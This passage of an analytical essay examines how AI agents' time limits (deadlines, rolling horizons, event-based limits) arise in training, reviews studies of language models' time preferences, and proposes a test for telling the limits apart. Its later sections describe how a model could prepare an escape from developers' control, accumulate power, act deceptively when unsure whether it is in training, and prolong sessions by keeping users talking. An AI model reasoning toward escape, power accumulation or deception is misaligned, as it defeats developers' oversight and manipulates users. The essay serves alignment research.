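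A short rolling window extends past the end of the episode only in the last steps, and only by a little, but ordinary training can lengthen it. At step 1, an agent with a 20-step window would choose 1 unit at step 20 over 50 units at step 90, which would lower its score for the episode by 49 units. If the training tasks contain many choices like this, training will tend to lengthen the window until it covers the whole episode from the first step. The window would then be 100 steps long and would extend past the end of the episode from step 2 onward. So the training that teaches an agent to plan ahead within an episode would also make a rolling horizon reach far beyond it.

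### When training could tell the two limits apart

An agent with a deadline at step 100 and an agent with a 100-step rolling horizon both give full weight to every remaining step of the episode. If nothing they do can affect what they care about after it ends, they rank their options in the same order and earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour either limit during training. Many simulated games meet this condition because they reset when the episode ends.

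The two agents behave differently if they can trade reward inside the episode for something after it. Suppose that at step 90 each can have either 1 unit at step 100 or 3 units at step 105. The agent with the deadline takes the 1 unit. The agent with the rolling horizon takes the 3 units, which come too late to count towards its score, so training will push it away from that choice. But training doesn't have to give it a deadline to do this. The agent would also take the 1 unit if it had a rolling horizon of 11 to 15 steps, or if it had a general dislike of such offers.

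The two also differ in the collecting problem, where a naive agent with a rolling horizon keeps waiting. At step 100 it has earned nothing, while the agent with the deadline collects just in time. This large difference in score appears only if the agent with the rolling horizon believes the offer will outlast the episode. If both agents know the offer lapses at step 100, both collect then.

Demski reaches a similar conclusion in *Defining Myopia*. When episodes are independent, strategies that span several of them bring no benefit, so training does not reward a model for finding them. Nor does training penalize a concern for later episodes, as long as that concern never changes what the model does. Demski also proposes to call a goal myopic if its weights cannot be written as a function of the date alone. By that definition, a rolling horizon of a million years is myopic and a deadline one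 minute away is not, so a model described as "myopic" could look almost any distance ahead.

Developers can lengthen the episode without meaning to. Suppose they train 100 copies of a model, update each one every ten days, and every 50 days replace the worst half with copies of the best. A copy that gives up some reward in one ten-day period to earn more in the next is more likely to survive. The episode in Carlsmith's sense has grown to at least 50 days, and a copy with a deadline at day 10 would now be replaced. A comment on *Open Problems with Myopia* similarly predicts that training that rewards single actions will discourage cooperation across time, while selection among whole models will allow some of it.

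### Dates, starting points and clocks

Training could not teach a model a single calendar date that marks the end of every episode, because the episodes end at different times. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each, one after another. A goal that ends at step 100 of the whole run fits the first episode but gives the model nothing to aim for in the other 999. A goal that ends at step 100,000 fits the last episode but extends past the end of every earlier one, by 99,900 steps for the first. A model whose goal ends in the year 2100 would behave throughout training as if the goal had no time limit.

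A start-anchored deadline and a rolling horizon can both apply to every episode, because neither is tied to a particular date. With a start-anchored deadline, a model would learn a rule for setting deadlines, such as "when a task begins, count 100 steps". Its deadlines after training would then depend heavily on what it treats as the beginning of a task. A conversation that goes on for months, with summaries replacing its older parts, might contain one beginning or hundreds. A model that treated every step as a new beginning would have a rolling horizon.

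A start-anchored deadline also requires the agent to count steps. At step k, it has to know that k−1 steps have passed to conclude that 101−k remain. If it loses count and always believes that all 100 steps are still to come, it gives weight to steps k to k+99, exactly as an agent with a 100-step rolling horizon does. At step 60, for example, it plans as far as step 159.

A slow clock has a milder effect. If the agent counts only every second step, then at step 61 it believes that 30 steps have passed and 70 remain, so it plans as far as step 130. Its deadline moves half a step later with each step, and it stops caring after step 200. An agent that missed one step in ten would stop caring after about step 111.

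Krueger remarks that an agent has only an impression of the time, which is a practical concern for start-anchored deadlines. A language model keeps track of a task largely through the text in front of it, and may lose count of its steps when that text gets too long and the earliest part drops out. A rolling horizon doesn't require a count. Giving the agent a reliable clock would show whether it had lost count or had a rolling horizon. At step 60, an agent that had lost count would go back to caring about the 41 steps that remain, while an agent with a rolling horizon would still care about the next 100.

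Even an agent that cares about a single step can act on longer concerns if it doesn't know which step it is at. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 unit now and takes 10 units from the agent at steps after 1,000. An agent that knows it is at step 5 presses the button. For an agent that gives probability p to being past step 1,000, pressing is worth

1 − 10p,

so it refrains if p is above 10%. Where the loss comes from presses at earlier steps, the calculation also assumes that the agent expects those earlier selves to have chosen as it does now. The same reasoning could apply to a model that cannot tell whether it is still in training. It might behave deceptively in case it is, because the possible benefit is larger than the cost.

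### Limits set by an event

Developers might hope that a model will learn to care about outcomes "until the session ends". This limit fits episodes of any length and doesn't require the model to count steps. It is also consistent over time, because at every step the model ranks possible courses of events by the same total, the reward up to the end of the session.

An agent may be able to move a time limit set by the end of a session. Suppose a session would normally end at step 100 and the agent earns 1 unit at every step. At step 95, it can give up 5 units to keep the user talking until step 120. An agent whose goal lasts until the session ends would gain 15 units by doing so, while an agent with a deadline at step 100 would lose 5. If the agent instead loses 1 unit at every step, it has a reason to end the session as early as possible. Reinforcement learning systems penalized at every step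 sometimes do this, even by getting themselves destroyed in a simulation.

Some of these limits resemble rolling horizons but depend on events rather than on the current time. "Until ten minutes after the user's last message" moves later every time the user writes. An agent that could predict all the user's messages would identify the same final minute from any point in the conversation, so its rankings would never reverse. It would still have a reason to keep the user writing, for example by ending every answer with a question, because each new message would extend the limit.

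Adding a fixed step limit removes part of the problem. With the limit "until the session ends or step 100, whichever comes first", the agent gains nothing by keeping the session open past step 100, though it may still have an incentive to end the session early. Giving the same reward for finishing the task regardless of the number of steps would remove that incentive too, at least once the task is done.

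### What language models say about waiting

In several experiments, researchers have asked language models to choose between money now and money later. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues offered models either $1,000 immediately or between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. They then fitted a hyperbolic curve and a geometric curve to each model's choices. The hyperbolic curve closely fitted the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, but the geometric curve did not. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with model size, while the geometric fit got worse.

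If GPT-4o had given no weight to money beyond the next 12 months, it would have refused any later payment, however large, and the curve would have dropped sharply. A close hyperbolic fit is evidence against any such cut-off within five years, at least for dollars. It doesn't show whether GPT-4o is consistent over time, because these answers could come from either an agent that restarts hyperbolic weights every day or a consistent agent that started with the same weights and updated them as time passed.

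Other results suggest that many models have no stable time preference. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models choices between a smaller, sooner payment and a larger, later one of about $25, $55 or $85. A model with any ordinary time preference should choose the later payment more often as the reward for waiting rises. Most of the models tested, including several that reason at length before answering, did not show this pattern. Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, two of the models with weak or irregular patterns, are small, so the contrast with *Utility Engineering* may partly reflect model size.

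Models may also be repeating what they have read about people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a model chose between 20 cents in four weeks and a shrinking sum in one week. It took the earlier payment at 17 cents and switched to the later one at 16. If it discounted geometrically at that rate, it would value a dollar a year away at between two and six cents. Asked to explain the switch, the model said it reflected a common pattern in which people often discount hyperbolically. That is a fair summary of the psychology literature but weak evidence about the model's own goals.

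*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses forced choices for a different purpose. Each choice is decided by a single word of output, so the researchers can alter the model's internal activity and see whether the word changes. This could eventually show where a model represents delay. But the study defines an option's value as λ(t)·r(t), where t is the delay until the reward arrives. The formula has no separate variable for the date on which the model chooses, so it cannot distinguish a deadline from a rolling horizon.

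The questions in all of these studies are set at a single moment. An agent with a deadline at step 100 and one with a 100-step rolling horizon would give the same answers at step 1, so these stated preferences cannot show which limit a model has.

### What training studies suggest

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) compared learning agents that were consistent over time with agents that were not. Earlier work by Fedus and colleagues had given agents hyperbolic weights but a single rule for choosing actions, which ignored how many steps had passed. This rule cannot be right for hyperbolic weights counted from the start of an episode, because the effect of a one-step delay changes as the episode goes on. With Moghimi and colleagues' example weights, a reward loses half its value if it is delayed from step 0 to step 1, but only an eleventh if it is delayed from step 9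 to step 10. Moghimi and colleagues' agents keep one list of weights, counted from the start, and choose actions according to the current step. Their method finds the best choice at a known final step and then works backwards.

In a simple environment, the consistent agent reached high rewards sooner and outperformed the other. Moghimi and colleagues also report notable improvements on Atari video games, a standard set of test environments. This suggests that training can favour start-anchored weights where the task rewards them and the agent knows what step it is at. But the researchers built the consistency into the method, rather than training a general model and finding that it had acquired a deadline. They also tested hyperbolic weights, not a sharp cut-off.

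For models whose goals nobody specifies, research on which traits spread during training is more relevant. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework that measures the training pressures behind a trait's rise or fall. *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes models more likely to seek reward for its own sake, and shows how this could happen in a toy model. In each environment, a model can either use a skill specific to that environment or reason about what will earn reward. The model comes to use the more successful approach more often, and it improves at whichever approach it uses. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage and carries over between environments, adding environments can make it dominant even if it was very rare at the start.

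The toy model is heavily simplified, as its author stresses. It doesn't cover time limits, and it leaves out any way for the specific skills to help the general one. If the same logic applied to time limits, the variety of episode lengths would matter. Suppose training uses episodes of 50, 100 and 1,000 steps. A start-anchored deadline of 100 steps would ignore most of the longest episodes and lose reward there. A deadline of 1,000 steps would leak, extending 950 steps past the end of the shortest episodes. "Until the episode ends" would fit all three lengths. So would a goal with no limit or a rolling horizon of at least 1,000 steps, provided training never penalized the model for looking too far ahead. Varied training would therefore make any particular fixed length less likely, but it might not discourage leaking.

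Training could strengthen a time limit that doesn't improve performance. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in how common a trait is to how closely it correlates with success. In a small simulation, reward depended on the quality of an action and not on the trait, but traits that tended to accompany good actions still became more common, and those that tended to accompany bad ones became rarer. If the attempts in which a model looked 200 steps ahead also happened to be its most careful ones, training could strengthen the 200-step window along with the care.

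Training may make reward itself the model's goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of a model saved at different stages of training and taught each one that its grader preferred one behavior while another authority, such as users or the law, called for a different one. Later versions sided with the grader more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect, so it may depend on the model or the details of its training. Neither experiment measured how far ahead a reward-seeking model looks. A model that wants reward only in the current episode stops caring when the episode ends, while one that always wants as much reward as possible over the next 1,000 steps keeps caring.

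### Asking the same question twice

To find out which limit a model has, an experimenter could offer it the same dated choice at two different times, as Halevy did with students. Suppose the model is working through numbered steps and always knows which step it has reached. At step 1 and again at step 50, the experimenter asks it to choose between 1 unit at step 100 and 3 units at step 105. Asking again at step 99 helps to identify present bias. The answers would be as follows.

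| Goal | Choice at step 1 | Choice at step 50 | Choice at step 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline at step 100 | 1 unit | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| Rolling horizon, N = 100 | 1 unit | 3 units | 3 units |
| Rolling horizon, N = 20 | No preference | No preference | 3 units |
| No limit, or geometric with γ = 0.9 | 3 units | 3 units | 3 units |
| Hyperbolic weights, restarted at every step | 3 units | 3 units | 1 unit |

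The last row weights a reward n steps away by 1/(1+n). At step 99, the single unit is worth 1/2 and the 3 units are worth 3/7.

The experimenter should put each question to a separate copy of the model that has reached the same point without having seen the question before, because a model that can see its first answer may repeat it to appear consistent. The units should be something the model has learned to pursue in training, since its opinions about dollars may be unrelated to its goals. The choice should also have real effects within the task. Running the test with and without a visible step counter would show whether a model that switches has a rolling horizon or has only lost count.

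The test is least reliable for the models of most concern, those that know they are in training and want to keep a goal that outlasts the episode. Such a model might choose the 1 unit every time, for the reason Carlsmith gives. Experimenters could reduce this risk by testing versions of the model from early in training, before it understands its situation, though its goals might change later.

### What each limit means for scheming

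Scheming can appeal to a model with a rolling horizon only if the benefit arrives within N−1 steps, and to a model with a deadline only if it arrives by the deadline. If the model can gain power only after the episode, a deadline at the episode's end rules out the motive to scheme, while a rolling horizon rules it out only when the benefit is more than N−1 steps away.

Suppose a model has a rolling horizon of 100 steps and could escape its developers' control at step 500. Before step 401, the escape lies outside its window and gives it no reason to prepare. From step 401 on, it has reason to prepare and could carry out a plan that needs 50 steps of preparation. A plan that needs 300 steps would fail if the preparation sets back the model's other goals, unless its earlier selves cooperate or the preparation also brings benefits sooner. Tests of such a model early in training might therefore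 find no sign of scheming and be falsely reassuring about its behaviour shortly before deployment.

A rolling horizon also never ends. At step 1 the model may acquire resources because they will be useful by step 100, and at step 100 it still has them and has reason to keep them for the next 99 steps. The model could accumulate power this way without any long-term plan. A model with a deadline at step 100 has no use for its resources after that step, but it has no reason to give them up either, and its goal gives no weight to any damage it leaves behind.

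Longer episodes make deadlines less reassuring. Carlsmith points out that if an episode lasts a month, a model that wants reward within it has a reason to join any attempt to seize control of the reward process that would succeed within the month. Training on month-long episodes still puts no direct pressure on a model to care about the distant future, but he suspects it makes such concern more likely, because the model gets used to thinking about long-term consequences. He says he finds part of this intuition hard to justify.

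Developers may also create long-term goals deliberately. Developers who want a model to maximise a company's profit over a year can't wait a year to score each attempt. Carlsmith expects they might instead reward short-term behaviour that looks likely to lead to profit, and hope that the model comes to care about the profit itself. If it does, its goal isn't limited to the training episode. The developers may also judge behaviour too roughly to distinguish the goal they want from a similar but harmful one.

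Training might also extend a short horizon because a scheming model would score well. Carlsmith doubts that this would happen easily, since training changes a model in small steps and each change has to improve the score. Lengthening a window from 10 steps to 11 gives a model no new reason to scheme if it still can't escape modification within 11 steps. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a schemer has to reason that it should seek a good score only as long as this serves its long-term goal. If that extra reasoning never affects behaviour in training, it may gradually disappear and leave a model that simply seeks a good score. Similarly, the part of a model that keeps track of a deadline may disappear if nothing in training depends on noticing that time is up.

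Even a one-step horizon is not a complete safeguard. In another version of the button in *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing it gains 1 unit now but loses 10 in the next episode. Refraining stands for deception because it gives up reward now for more later. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press the button. But if it expects its predecessor to have reasoned exactly as it does, it may conclude that the total is −9 if they both press and 0 if they both refrain, and so refrain. Training on games of this kind could teach a model to press the button anyway, according to a comment on the post.
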